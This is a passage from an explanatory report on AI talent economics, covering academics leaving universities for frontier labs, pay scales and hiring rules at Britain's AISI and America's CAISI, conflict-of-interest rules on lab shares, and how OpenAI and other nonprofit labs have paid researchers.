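Miserocchi and colleagues then compared researchers who joined the six companies with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing 46 percent fewer AI papers and about 65 percent fewer papers in other parts of computer science, relative to the tenure-track group. The economists estimate that, in total, about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other papers are published each year because researchers choose the companies.

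They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it could be too high or too low. Researchers who hope to join Google may publish more than usual beforehand. If someone who normally writes two papers a year writes three while looking for a job, and then one a year at the company, the data show a fall of two when the real fall is one. But before the move, people who joined the companies were increasing their output faster than the tenure-track group. If their output would have kept growing that fast at a university, the true loss is larger.

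The papers that companies do publish are often good. After joining one of the six companies, researchers became more likely to write an AI paper that ranked in the most cited tenth, and less likely to write a paper that highly cited in other areas. Databases, security and robotics had some of the largest declines. Miserocchi and colleagues worry particularly about security and robotics, because academics in those fields can check independently whether companies' systems are safe.

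Professors' departures also affect their students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied an earlier wave of departures in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2024. As Miserocchi and colleagues summarize it, students founded fewer start-ups after technology companies hired away their AI professors. This could eventually hurt the companies too, since they buy start-ups and hire their founders.

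### How much of the movement is due to pay?

Neither of the two 2026 studies can show how many researchers left because of the money. Pay rose in the same years as companies acquired far more computing power and data than universities had, so the jobs became more interesting as well as better paid. Akcigit and colleagues report that after 2017, the annual rate at which young researchers moved to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and it works best with a lot of data and computing power. The large companies could offer these resources as well as high salaries, so the timing doesn't show which of them drew researchers away.

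The 63 percent premium doesn't settle the question either, because it measures what people earned after they left, which may be much more than it took to persuade them. A professor who would have left for a 10 percent raise looks the same in the data as one who would have turned down anything less than 60 percent.

The ICLR comparison is a little more informative. The accepted and rejected authors had similar careers beforehand and probably wanted similar things, so the difference in where they went must come largely from employers' interest in them. But a company that wants someone offers a job, salary, shares and computing power together, and Miserocchi and colleagues did not measure pay, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

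A better test would compare researchers whose offers differed for reasons unrelated to their ability or the work. For example, a university with money to match outside offers for only half its staff might choose that half by lottery and compare how many in each group stayed. Without such a test, the fairest reading is that pay contributed to the departures by an unknown amount. In a typical year, over 96 percent of academic AI researchers stayed, although many may never have had an offer.

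### The departures of 2026

The companies now recruit well beyond computer science. In July 2026 the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the top prize in his field and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that three economics professors had also been hired since May, Alexander Imas of Chicago by Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia by Anthropic. Jones and his colleague Andrew Hall are both away from Stanford's business school this year. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the school's dean, Sarah Soule, has said she worries about losing faculty.

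Computer science departments have lost people too. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said faculty departures had risen sharply this year.

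Nobody seems to have carefully counted the professors working at AI companies. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites a rough count from The Atlantic, which found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. They are a small part of the companies' staff, since Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, but they could otherwise have trained several hundred PhD students. Universities lose more students than professors to industry. 爱范儿 also cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, while the share staying in academia fell from 42 percent to 20 percent.

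The loss includes work on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and study. One of Koyejo's PhD students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that as talent moved to labs with closed models, the West would become less able to compete with China in open models.

### Leave and joint posts

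Many of these professors have not resigned. Tsimerman, Jones, Imas and Korinek are on leave, as Tiku reports, and Jain took a sabbatical. Citing an announcement from Berkeley, ktwu01 writes on the personal website *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* that Jelani Nelson gave up the chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department to start an "industrial leave" at Anthropic. Counting every move to a frontier lab as a resignation would therefore exaggerate the loss.

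Leave makes it easier for a professor to join a company, because she keeps her university job while she finds out whether she likes working there. It also gives the university some chance of getting her back, with knowledge she could not have gained on campus. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud and later returned. But while a professor is away, the university has to find someone else to teach her courses and supervise her students, and it cannot fill her post permanently.

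Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who went on leave from a tenured post at the University of Illinois to work at Anthropic, is staying at the company. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he would leave the university in the fall.

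Unvested shares also give professors a reason not to return from leave. A professor on two years of leave, with a grant that vests evenly over four, would give up half of it by returning on time. A university that allows only one year of leave would learn sooner whether she is coming back, but she would have to give up three-quarters of the grant to return.

A joint post avoids this choice by letting a professor work for a university and a company at the same time. It is also one of the few ways a university employee can receive a company's shares without leaving. Yann LeCun, for instance, stepped back from full-time work at New York University to direct Meta's AI research. Sternlicht (2025) reports in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that joint posts were once common, but the professors she interviewed disagreed about whether they had become rarer.

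The Census records suggest no decline in second jobs up to 2021. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9 percent of academic AI researchers had a second job between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5 percent between 2017 and 2021. Second jobs in industry supplied 7.6 percent of their earnings in the later period, up from 6.3 percent. The true figures are probably higher because the records leave out most consulting. However, the records include second jobs of every kind, from a few hours a week at a local firm to a half-time post at Google. They also don't cover the years since ChatGPT's release, when frontier labs have become more secretive and may be less willing to share an employee with a university.

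Both arrangements leave the university with a professor who has a financial interest in a company she may be asked to judge. The prospect of such a job may also influence people who have never taken one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future, and he thinks this can narrow what academics study and recommend. He has said publicly that he would never work for a large technology company. His account is one person's impression, but if he is right, the pay gap affects the independence of academics who stay as well as the number who leave.

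### Should universities pay their stars more?

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in the Nature essay *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, argue that a rich university should not try to match these offers, even if it could match some of them, perhaps with a technology billionaire's money. They think companies that offer one researcher $250 million believe in the software industry's legend of an engineer ten times as good as anyone else. They say science depends on teams and on institutions that outlast their members.

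The fuller version on Schneier's website, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cites a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that papers by larger teams had more impact. The most cited scientists tend to have many co-authors on their best-known work, and Nobel laureates have also come to publish with larger teams. Sanders and Schneier point to the first detection of gravitational waves and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as achievements of strong institutions.

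This evidence doesn't show that the companies are wasting their money. Large teams may do better partly because outstanding scientists attract colleagues and funding, which would make those scientists worth a lot. Frontier labs, unlike universities, also have computing budgets large enough to make a slightly better researcher worth a very high salary. Sanders and Schneier's argument is therefore more convincing as advice to universities than as a criticism of Meta.

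Their example of AlphaFold also raises doubt about whether strong institutions keep their people. Nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold paper's full-time core authors have left Google, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 爱范儿. Those who left include John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work and has since joined Anthropic.

One of Sanders and Schneier's three proposals is that universities should build AI as a public good. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing center did this with Apertus, a language model whose code, data and parameters are all public. Such a project lets researchers build a large model without joining a company, which should appeal to people who care about openness. It is less likely to keep someone who wants to work on the most capable models, since Apertus is not meant to compete with them. Sanders and Schneier give no figures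 on whether Apertus has helped the Swiss universities recruit or keep anyone.

They also want universities to offer rewards other than money. Tenure committees would give credit for advising governments, maintaining free software and explaining research to the public, and universities would defend their researchers against political and corporate pressure. These changes would cost little and would probably please academics who already do such work. Some people do turn the companies down for such reasons. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, and warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Still, people who write essays about staying are unlikely to be typical of those with an offer.

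Sanders and Schneier argue that researchers will accept less money, citing studies in which industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than jobs that forbid it. A discount that size would help a university compete with a modest industry offer. But to compete with an offer of $1 million a year, the university would still have to pay $800,000, about twice what a researcher at the threshold of the academic top 1 percent earned in 2021. Tenure and teaching may also be worth something to the researcher, but they would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to make up the difference.

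The remaining proposal is to pay people more equally, by raising the pay of graduate students and postdocs and limiting increases for prominent professors. Higher junior pay has the best chance of keeping people, because young researchers leave most often and universities can sometimes compete with their offers. Suppose a postdoc earning $50,000 has an offer of $160,000 from an ordinary technology company. Raising her salary to $80,000 cuts the gap from $110,000 to $80,000, so she now stays if she values academic life and the chance of a professorship at $90,000 a year. Giving 30 postdocs the same raise would cost $900,000 a year before benefits, about what a frontier lab pays one ordinary researcher.

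Limiting senior staff pay would cover only a small part of that. If ten professors on $300,000 each gave up a 3 percent raise, the university would save $90,000, enough for three of the 30 postdocs. It might also lose one of the professors, although the raise would have made little difference to anyone with an offer from a frontier lab.

The young researchers universities most want to keep are the hardest to keep with raises. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers with average citations and ten years' experience. A postdoc in the first group may earn $50,000 and have a $1 million offer from a frontier lab. A $30,000 raise would reduce that gap from $950,000 to $920,000.

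## How do government institutes hire under pay caps?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government, and its best-paid researchers earn £145,000 a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work on a much smaller budget. Both must set salaries under pay rules written for ordinary civil servants. AISI has stretched those rules a long way, but its top salary is still well below the bottom of the salary range in OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher, even without equity.

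### How AISI pays more than the civil-service scale

AISI pays technical staff above the civil-service scale through a technical allowance. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance comes in the ordinary paycheck and staff can spend it however they like. Unlike base salary, it doesn't add to their pension.

The table gives the pay scale in AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advertisement. The last column is 28.97 percent of the base.

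| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

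The allowance makes up nearly half of the salary at level 7. Because levels 6 and 7 have the same base, a promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises the salary by £10,000 to £20,000 but doesn't raise the pension contribution.

AISI's top salary is still £145,000, the same as last year. A 2025 advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, split it into £68,770 of base pay and a £76,230 allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so researchers at the top of the scale gain only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions, while inflation reduces what their salary can buy. At level 4, the base also rose, from £44,195 to £47,355, but the salary range did not change.

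With the pension contribution, the top package comes to about £166,600. The contribution is only a rough guide to the pension's worth, because the scheme promises a retirement income rather than an individual pot of money. A 50-year-old may value the pension at more than the £21,600 annual contribution, while a 28-year-old who plans to stay for two years will probably ignore it.

At $1.30 to the pound, the bottom of OpenAI's salary range is about £227,000, or £60,000 more than AISI's top package including pension. OpenAI adjusts salaries for location, so it may pay less in London. But salary is the smaller part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary frontier-lab researcher receives about $1 million a year including shares, which is roughly £770,000, or more than four and a half times the AISI package. The gap stays large even after discounting the shares for risk, since the $1 million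 offer in the earlier example had a certainty equivalent of $812,000, or about £625,000.

AISI competes much better against universities. Its lowest technical salary is £65,000, or about $85,000, while Epoch AI puts an American postdoc's pay at around $50,000. A young academic can therefore get a large raise by joining the institute. The allowance makes this possible, since the level 3 base salary of £39,850 would be close to a postdoc's pay.

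Managers don't earn much more than researchers. In June 2026, AISI advertised for a new director at £100,000 to £162,500. The director and a chief research officer together lead about 200 people, but the top of that range is only £17,500 more than a level 7 researcher's pay. AISI therefore has little room to raise researchers' pay without paying them more than their director.

### Hiring without an open competition

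British civil-service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time. Candidates in the AI industry expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 when the needs of the service justify it.

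AISI asked for help in 2024. Its department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and needed technical skills it couldn't find elsewhere in government. The commission then tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people on conditions fixed in advance. These conditions covered the type of job and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioral interviews. AISI reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the commission later increased the number of exemptions the department could use. The commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

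The arrangement makes hiring faster but doesn't raise anyone's pay. The commission describes exemptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so researchers hired this way get less of the job security that usually helps compensate for a lower civil-service salary.

It isn't clear how much faster hiring has become. The commission is a regulator describing its own success, and its account omits how many people AISI hired this way and how long it took. AISI's usual process for technical jobs consists of a written application, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, which would be hard to finish in a week.

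AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, but security vetting for some posts requires two or more years of recent residence in Britain.

### Staffing and strain in 2026

AISI thinks its pay needs to improve. In 2026 it advertised for a "Pay and Reward Lead" to develop better offers for technical staff, including changes to the allowance, measures to keep people and "non-standard reward approaches". The advertisement describes pay and retention as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technical officer. It lists "improved clarity and momentum" on senior pay as one measure of success, which suggests that earlier attempts moved slowly.

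The job pays £44,620, less than a third of a level 7 salary, and newcomers to the civil service can expect to start at the bottom of the pay band. Whoever takes it can write proposals but can't approve them. Large changes to pay would probably need agreement well beyond the institute, since the advertised role involves working with people across government.

A shortage of recruits can leave a government unit with money it can't spend. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence builds AI tools for the civil service and belongs to the same department as AISI. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the department mainly blamed recruitment delays. The unit had 46 employees in June 2025, when it was supposed to have 70.

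AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff despite offering salaries far below those of frontier labs. In November 2026 its careers page listed no open technical jobs, although the institute was still inviting researchers with unusual ideas to register an interest. It may have filled its posts, run out of money for new ones, or started approaching people directly.

AISI's team also seems to be good. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Companies have some reason to mention a government tester in such documents, but little reason to invent flaws in their own models.

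Keeping senior people may be harder than recruiting junior ones. AISI's careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal on the attractions of working there, and lists them as its former chief scientist and former research director. The institute advertised for a permanent director in June 2026, after an interim director had been in charge since September 2025. The advertisement asks for a non-binding commitment of at least three years. In September 2026, the government gave Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, additional roles as AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes aren't evidence that pay drove anyone out, since scientists and officials change jobs for many reasons.

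Several AISI employees have taken leave or sought professional counseling for mental-health reasons, according to 전자신문's *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (2026), a Korean summary of a September Financial Times report. Four people with knowledge of the matter cited the intense testing before each new model comes out and how quickly the technology was spreading and improving.

Frontier labs decide when to release their models, so AISI has little control over its busiest weeks. Hiring more testers would spread the work, but the pay limits make experienced ones hard to hire. The pressure also makes the job less attractive to candidates. If a candidate would give up £100,000 a year to work on AI safety for the government, but would want £30,000 to put up with the pressure, AISI can pay her at most £70,000 less than its rival. People at frontier labs work under pressure too, and nobody has measured how the pressure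 compares.

### The American center

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* used the name CAISSI, with "SI" for Super Intelligence in place of "AI". CAISI is still the more familiar name.

Most federal employees cannot earn more than a fixed ceiling of a little under $200,000 a year. Senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times that, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Five times the ceiling is nearly $1 million, close to Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab. In dollars, CAISI's ceiling is about the same as AISI's top salary of $188,500, so individual pay limits aren't the main difference between the two institutes.

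CAISI can pay fewer people than AISI. It has about $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which would put AISI's budget close to $90 million. AISI has about 200 people, so CAISI must have fewer than 67.

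CAISI's whole budget would pay for 15 ordinary frontier-lab researchers at $1 million each, with nothing left for computers. It has still attracted some well-known people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

None of CAISI's six teams was hiring at the end of September. CAISI hires only American citizens, which rules out many of the AI researchers who live in the United States. Staff have to work in person, but CAISI has offices in both San Francisco and Washington, so a recruit from a frontier lab may not have to move.

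Government agencies have several ways to hire specialists without the usual procedure. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines which of them would work in an emergency, such as the theft of a powerful model.

| Route | Whom an agency can bring in | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | People on loan from universities and nonprofits, with the cost shared | Excludes staff of for-profit companies |
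| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, paid or unpaid | May not do work that regular employees do |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 60 days in any 12 months |
| Schedule A, university faculty | Professors, for scientific work | 130 working days a year |
| Schedule A, fellowships and exchanges | Participants in programs the agency sets up | Up to four years |

None of these routes lets an agency permanently hire a frontier-lab researcher at close to her current pay. The loan arrangement could let an agency share the cost of a large salary, but it excludes the companies that pay most such salaries. The exchange programs could bring in company staff for longer, but an agency would have to set one up first.

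LawAI finds that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret-level security clearance takes several months for most people, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. AISI's candidates also have to pass security checks, but British rules allow it to hire foreigners for most technical work.

### Why shares make public service difficult

Some researchers at frontier labs could easily afford to take a government salary because their shares have already made them rich. For someone with $10 million, the difference between $190,000 and $1 million a year may not matter much. But those shares also create a conflict of interest.

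A federal criminal law forbids officials to take a substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers the financial interests of a spouse and of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. LawAI notes that share options and similar grants can create a conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even before any have vested.

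Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for CAISI with $2 million of vested shares and another $1 million that the company will let vest later. If she tests a new Claude model and finds a serious flaw, her report could delay its release and lower the value of her holdings. She can avoid working on Anthropic's models, but then CAISI loses her help with the models she knows best. She may also have to avoid some work on OpenAI's and Google's models, since a rival's delay could help Anthropic.

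She could sell the vested shares instead. Anthropic's listing has made this easier, but its staff can sell only in stages. An OpenAI employee may have to wait for a tender offer. She would also give up any later gains. Someone who sold $2 million of Anthropic shares at the May 2026 valuation would have missed a gain of about $1.1 million by November.

The unvested $1 million is harder to deal with, because she can't sell it. Anthropic could let it vest early so she could sell it before starting work. But regular federal employees can't accept outside pay for their government service, and LawAI warns that early vesting could break this rule. She might get a waiver. Otherwise she would have to give up the $1 million as well as most of her salary.

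One of the government's exceptions for temporary staff is the "special government employee", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep a salary from another employer. LawAI considers the status well suited to emergencies. The criminal law on financial interests still applies, so a researcher on loan from Anthropic could not test Anthropic's models for the government.

These rules matter because a government's assessment of a model is useful to the public only if the people who write it don't gain from the result. If the rules let frontier-lab staff move in and out with their shares, companies would have more reason to doubt CAISI's reports on their rivals. The rules work best for people who have already sold their shares and moved the money elsewhere, such as into a diversified fund. Recruiting them would be easier just after tender offers and once restrictions on selling newly listed shares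 expire.

### What happened to Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. The department, however, said it was still completing the paperwork to hire Burns when it chose Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

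Both versions describe a researcher who agreed to lead a government institute and lost the post almost at once. Transformer's account doesn't include the pay or shares that Burns gave up to take the job. People who leave a frontier lab usually lose their unvested shares, so a small risk of dismissal can put them off.

Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 in cash and has $1.8 million of shares that will vest over the next three years. A government job would pay her $190,000. Taking it for three years would cost her $630,000 in salary and $1.8 million in shares, or $2.43 million in total. If she values the work at $900,000 a year, or $2.7 million over three years, she comes out $270,000 ahead.

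If the government dismisses her in the first week, she can find another job at $400,000, but she will have lost her shares. If the chance of this is 20 percent, she can expect to lose $144,000 (20 percent of $1.8 million less 80 percent of $270,000). She should refuse the job if she thinks the chance is higher than about 13 percent. A new employer might give her fresh shares, which would make the risk easier to accept. Even so, the risk of early dismissal does more harm to an employer that recruits from frontier labs than to one that recruits from universities, whose staff have no shares to lose.

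Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Three people were chosen to lead CAISI between April and July, none of them permanently. A researcher considering a job there could not know who would set her priorities.

A candidate would also have reason to wonder whether her work at CAISI would be published or influence policy. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, and that the center had little influence when the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Public employers often offer influence and publication to make up for low pay. CAISI's political troubles have reduced both, and a larger salary budget would not restore them.

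### What the proposed remedies would fix

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to avoid civil-service pay. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a private organization that works for an agency under a long-term agreement. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. The new center would set its own salaries and hiring procedures and let researchers publish.

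This would remove the ceiling on pay, but higher salaries would still need funding. The Federation compares the full version of its center to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person for salaries, computers, buildings and everything else, so a center with the same budget would pay most of its staff less than the federal ceiling.

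The smaller version might compete better on pay. The Federation suggests a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. With 60 people and $30 million a year, it would have about $417,000 per person for pay and overheads after spending $5 million on computing. If it paid its support staff modestly, it could come close to industry offers for new PhDs, which the Federation puts at about twice the federal ceiling. It would have to hire fewer people to afford a senior researcher at five times the ceiling.

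The Federation expects the freedom to do important research to make up for some of the remaining pay gap. It says many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite much lower pay, but it gives no numbers. The Census records up to 2021 show young academics leaving for industry at a growing rate. The center would also take time to set up. Recent ones took about 18 months from the first announcement, and they depend on Congress for money every year. Staff would probably be safer from sudden dismissal than Burns was because they would work for the contractor, not the White House, but the government could still cut the center's budget.

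LawAI argues that the government could never afford to keep hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries, and that people who stay in government may fall behind the technology anyway. It therefore suggests a national AI reserve corps of experts who would keep their ordinary jobs, train together and join the government for short periods during a crisis. The government would complete their security checks in advance, and the law would protect their jobs while they were away, as it does for military reservists.

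Pay matters much less under this plan, since a reservist keeps her career and her unvested shares. The corps would also save most of the months that hiring and clearance now take. But it couldn't replace CAISI's permanent staff, who test models throughout the year. Conflicts of interest would also remain, and they could be serious in the emergencies LawAI has in mind. If a thief copied a frontier lab's model, most of the people who understood it best would own shares in that lab.

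LawAI also wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for AI security experts, or to let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The second change would let a company and an agency split a salary, so the agency could borrow someone who earns several times the federal ceiling. A frontier lab could then be paying part of the salary of an official who may influence its regulation, and LawAI says the change would need safeguards against this. The government's personnel office could make a smaller change without Congress by adding a Schedule A category for AI emergencies.

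Agencies could also use contractors more often. Independent contractors generally don't fall under the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, and an agency could sign agreements with them before it needed their help. This would make expertise easier to buy, but if a contractor also worked for a company the agency was examining, the agency would have to write its own protections into the contract.

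All these plans need someone in government who can recognize a good researcher. LawAI finds that many hiring managers lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates quickly, and recommends funding specialist recruiters. AISI uses technical interviews to assess candidates, and the Civil Service Commission made those interviews a condition of its exemptions.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules allowed the bill to provide. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, slightly more than AISI has. CAISI could then employ several times as many people as it does now, though the federal pay cap would still apply. Transformer suggests that writing the center's duties into law could also help with recruiting, because researchers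 would have less reason to fear that a new administration would close it.

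## How do nonprofit labs pay and keep researchers without shares?

Nonprofit labs set their own salaries, so they don't face the pay caps that constrain AISI and CAISI, but they have to replace the shares that companies offer with cash. OpenAI's attempt is the best documented. It opened as a nonprofit in December 2015 and in 2019 set up a company that could grant equity. Its tax filings are public, and a lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, revealed many of their emails.

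### OpenAI from 2015 to 2019

Altman expected researchers to want more than a salary. In June 2015, according to the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he suggested that the new lab pay competitively and add shares from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest, because the shares' value wouldn't depend on what the researchers built. Musk objected that the mixture would muddle people's incentives, but the first offer letters still included both $175,000 a year and a 0.25 percent interest in each batch of start-ups that went through Y Combinator during the researcher's time at the lab.

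On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers.

OpenAI's recruits gave up very different amounts of pay. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. OpenAI's offer to him was worth roughly $400,000, or $850,000 less, including a $125,000 annual bonus that the founding team could take in exchange for their Y Combinator shares. John Schulman's offer from DeepMind was only $250,000, though he thought he could easily get $300,000, so he may have lost nothing by joining the nonprofit.

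People who joined after the launch got a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take as shares in Y Combinator or in Musk's company SpaceX. Greg Brockman, another founder, assumed that nobody could sell the Y Combinator shares for eight years and discounted their value by 20 percent a year. To match a $125,000 bonus, the shares had to be worth about $750,000 after eight years ($125,000 divided by 0.8 eight times). Brockman admitted that the shares were hard to value exactly.

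OpenAI exceeded its standard offer the first time it was tested, when recruiting Ian Goodfellow from Google. Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 a year in stock. He told OpenAI that money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman planned to offer him the founding team's terms and asked whether to go higher if Google fought to keep him. Musk told Brockman to do whatever it took. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that, according to OpenAI's tax filing, Goodfellow was paid more than $800,000 in 2016, though he worked there for only part of the year.

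The same filing lists more than $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's top researcher, which is seven times the founding team's standard salary. He said he had turned down offers of several times as much, according to Teslarati, which quotes his statement to the New York Times. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including just over $7 million on salaries and benefits. Sutskever and Goodfellow together received more than a third of that $7 million.

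OpenAI could afford a few such salaries but not hundreds. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He wanted OpenAI to grow from 100 people at the end of that year to 900 at the end of 2020. At $500,000 each, 900 people would have cost $450 million a year. A few months earlier, Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, and Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible.

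In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to "attract employees with startup-like equity". Investors and employees would get a limited return, and the nonprofit would own everything above the limit. The first investors' limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI negotiated each limit separately. People who joined earlier got higher limits, according to a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program. For example, with a limit of ten times, a $500,000 grant could pay at most $5 million. If the company's value rose fiftyfold, making the grant worth $25 million, the nonprofit would get the other $20 million.

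Pay was one reason for the change, but probably not the main one. OpenAI LP had only about 100 staff in March 2019, and paying them $500,000 each would have cost $50 million a year, which large donors might have covered. Computing was going to cost billions, and in a later account of its history, OpenAI attributed the change to its need for capital.

Cash pay fell once OpenAI had equity to offer. The nonprofit's filing for 2023 lists $322,201 for Sutskever, one of the highest figures on the form, according to Fortune (2024). That is about a sixth of what he received in 2016, but it excludes any gain on equity.

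### What nonprofits advertise now

Some nonprofits now match frontier labs' salaries, though not their shares. In November 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours listed research jobs at Redwood Research, which studies the risk of misaligned AI, at $350,000 to $850,000, the same range as in Anthropic's latest advertisement for an interpretability researcher. Both ends of the salary range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (2026) are within $10,000 of OpenAI's for an alignment researcher. METR offers more to security engineers, judging by its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* (2026), probably because almost any technology company would hire them.

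Some nonprofit labs pay much less than OpenAI. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* and two advertisements from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *Research Scientist, Asta* and *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*, list top salaries below the bottom of OpenAI's range. Ai2 also offers a bonus but doesn't state its size. Ai2's pay compares better with that of universities. Its postdoc position, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, pays about three times what Epoch AI estimates an American postdoc earns.

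| Organization | Job | Advertised pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Postdoctoral researcher | $159,650 | November 2026 |
| Ai2 | Research scientist | $167,030–$260,570, plus bonus | November 2026 |
| Ai2 | Senior research engineer | $174,240–$261,360, plus bonus | October 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | 2026 |
| METR | Evaluation staff | $286,000–$503,000 | 2026 |
| METR | Security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | 2026 |
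| Redwood Research | Empirical researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | November 2026 |

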